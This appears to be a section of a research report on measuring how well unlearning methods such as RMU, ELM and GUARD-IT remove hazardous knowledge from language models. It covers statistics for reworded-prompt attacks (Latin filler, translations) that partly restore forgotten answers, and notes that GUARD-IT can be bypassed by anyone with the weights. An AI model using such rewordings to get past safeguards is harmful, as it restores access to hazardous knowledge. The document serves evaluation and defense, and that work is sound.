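When an evaluation tests many rewordings, the highest score is usually above the model's true accuracy, because each score is noisy. Suppose twenty rewordings have no effect, so that the true accuracy is 30.2 percent for each, and the errors in their scores are independent. The highest score would average 32.6 percent, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, and would exceed 33.8 percent about one time in twenty.

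Jang and colleagues' main results for RMU on Zephyr-7B include 19 altered versions of the questions. The letter score was 30.2 percent on the unaltered questions and 33.4 percent with Latin filler, the highest-scoring version. Under the same assumptions, noise alone would produce a best score at least that high about 13 percent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The model scored higher on only five of the 19 versions than on the unaltered questions.

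This calculation is still the wrong one, because the errors are not independent. Every version uses the same 1,273 questions, and if those happen to suit the model, all the scores go up together. A better test compares the answers question by question. Let b be the number of questions the model gets wrong originally and right after rewording, and c the number that change the other way. Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

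The significance test counts only the questions that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. When researchers pick the best of 19 rewordings, z must be at least about 2.8 for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

With Latin filler, the number of correct answers rose from 385 to 425, so 40 more answers improved than got worse (b − c = 40). If 70 improved and 30 got worse, z is 4.0, and the gain is very unlikely to be luck. If 290 improved and 250 got worse, z is only 1.7. The gain passes the test only if no more than about 205 answers changed between right and wrong. The totals don't show how many changed, so researchers would need to publish the model's answer to every question.

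The paper reports two sets of letter scores for this RMU model, and the differences between them also indicate how noisy the scores are. Scores for the same prompt typically differ by about one point, and those for the Vietnamese translation differ by 2.7. Latin filler raises the score in both sets, so the gain is probably real for these questions, but it may not carry over to other biology questions.

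Evaluators can avoid the selection problem by choosing the best rewording on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. The standard error would rise to about 1.8 points, but picking a rewording that scored highest partly by chance would no longer inflate the reported score. Near-duplicate questions would have to stay in the same half.

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. TOFU tests whether an unlearned model's scores on the forgotten facts differ detectably from those of a model never trained on them, and it counts a p-value above 0.05 as a pass. A small Llama model unlearned with GUARD-IT passed with 40 questions to forget (p = 0.77) but failed with 200 (p = 0.0014). The larger set is harder to forget, but it also makes differences easier to detect. A WMDP evaluation that makes this comparison should therefore report the size of the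 difference and its margin of error along with the test result.

### How much of the lost accuracy came back?

A gain of three points means more if unlearning removed ten points than if it removed forty. The recovered fraction takes this into account:

recovered fraction = (reworded − unlearned) / (base − unlearned)

Here "unlearned" and "base" are the two models' scores on the original questions, and "reworded" is the unlearned model's score on the altered questions. With Jang and colleagues' base score of 66.5 percent, the recovered fraction for ELM with Hindi filler is (57.1 − 30.2) / (66.5 − 30.2), or 74 percent. The recovered fraction for RMU with Latin filler is 9 percent.

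The formula can badly overstate recovery when used with output scores, which count refusals and gibberish as wrong answers. The RMU model had an output score of 14.3 percent and wrote no valid letter on 63 percent of the questions. Suppose a new prompt makes it pick a random letter for each of those questions and leaves its other answers unchanged. Its score would rise to about 30.1 percent, and the recovered fraction would be (30.1 − 14.3) / (66.5 − 14.3), or 30 percent. The model would seem to have regained almost a third of what it had lost, when it had only guessed.

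Something similar happened when Doshi and Stickland used worked examples from professional law. The recovered fraction for RMU on biology is 25 percent when calculated from the output score, but 7 percent when unanswered questions get the credit that guessing would earn. An evaluation should calculate the fraction from letter scores or credited scores, and report the share of questions answered next to it.

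The fraction can also be too low if the base model does worse on the altered questions. Suppose the base model scores 66 percent on the original questions and 50 percent on a translation, while the unlearned model scores 30 percent on the originals and 50 percent on the translation. The formula gives 20/36, or 56 percent, even though the two models do equally well on the translation. Using the base model's score on the translation instead gives 100 percent. That correction becomes unreliable if the base model does hardly better than guessing on the translation, because the denominator is then close to zero.

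A high recovered fraction also doesn't necessarily mean that hazardous knowledge came back. If an RMU model's score rose only to the 46 or 47 percent estimated for a never-trained Zephyr, its recovered fraction would still be about 45 percent. The residual access measure that Skow and colleagues used on invented facts avoids this problem by subtracting the score of a never-trained reference.

The fraction is also noisier when its denominator is small. RMU removed about 36 points on biology but only about 16 on cybersecurity, so a two-point error in the numerator shifts the fraction by about 6 percentage points on biology and 13 on cybersecurity.

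### Harmless questions in the same formats

An evaluation should also report a general benchmark score, such as MMLU, because a model that has lost the ability to answer anything will also fail the hazardous questions. Batorski and Swoboda report 27 percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions both after NPO and after gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while training on retain texts. The WMDP score doesn't show that the NPO model still scored 51 percent on MMLU, while the gradient-difference model scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing.

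An evaluation should report accuracy on harmless questions in every format it tests, because a model can lose its ability in one format and keep it in another. Jang and colleagues' RMU model wrote a valid letter on 95 percent of the 100 harmless TinyMMLU questions but on only 37 percent of the biology questions, which shows that RMU didn't break letter-writing in general. However, their results include harmless scores only for the unaltered format. If translating the questions or turning them into poems lowered accuracy on harmless questions as much as on WMDP questions, a low WMDP score in that format would be weak evidence of unlearning.

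An evaluation should also report whether the model's free-form answers are readable. Turani and colleagues tested a method called PDU on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model kept nearly all of its general ability by the benchmark's measure, and it passed the comparison with a reference model never trained on the forgotten facts, with a p-value of 0.58. But its answers about the forgotten authors scored only 0.42 out of 1 on a readability classifier, compared with 0.92 for the reference. The unlearned model therefore still differed from one never trained on the facts, which writes ordinary sentences about them even if they are wrong.

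The best harmless questions would come from subjects close to the hazardous one, such as introductory virology for the biology test. Researchers should reword them with the same tool they use on the WMDP questions, show the same number of options and read the answers in the same way. Adding a term from the forget set to some of them, as Thaker and colleagues did, would show whether the vocabulary makes the model fail. If an unlearned model does badly on these questions and the base model does well, the unlearned model's low WMDP score can't count as evidence of selective forgetting.

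### From test answers to real harm

WMDP tests a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and leaves out the most sensitive material, so even a complete table would measure only how well a model answers that kind of question. Someone trying to cause harm would also need to combine many facts, obtain materials, carry out practical work and correct mistakes. A model could help with some of these steps using knowledge WMDP doesn't test. It could also answer many WMDP questions without helping a user in practice.

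The amount of harm also depends on what else the person can use. Unlearning a fact makes little difference if a web search finds it in a minute, or if the model can run that search itself. It might matter more if the fact is hard to find, or if the user wouldn't know what to look for. To measure this, an evaluation would have to compare how well people do on a realistic but safe task with and without the model. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can't replace that comparison.

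An evaluation should also report who controls the model. GUARD-IT and RMU have similar cybersecurity scores on Zephyr-7B, but Turani and colleagues intend GUARD-IT only for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Anyone with the weights could run the model without GUARD-IT and get the original 43 percent score, with no rewording or retraining.
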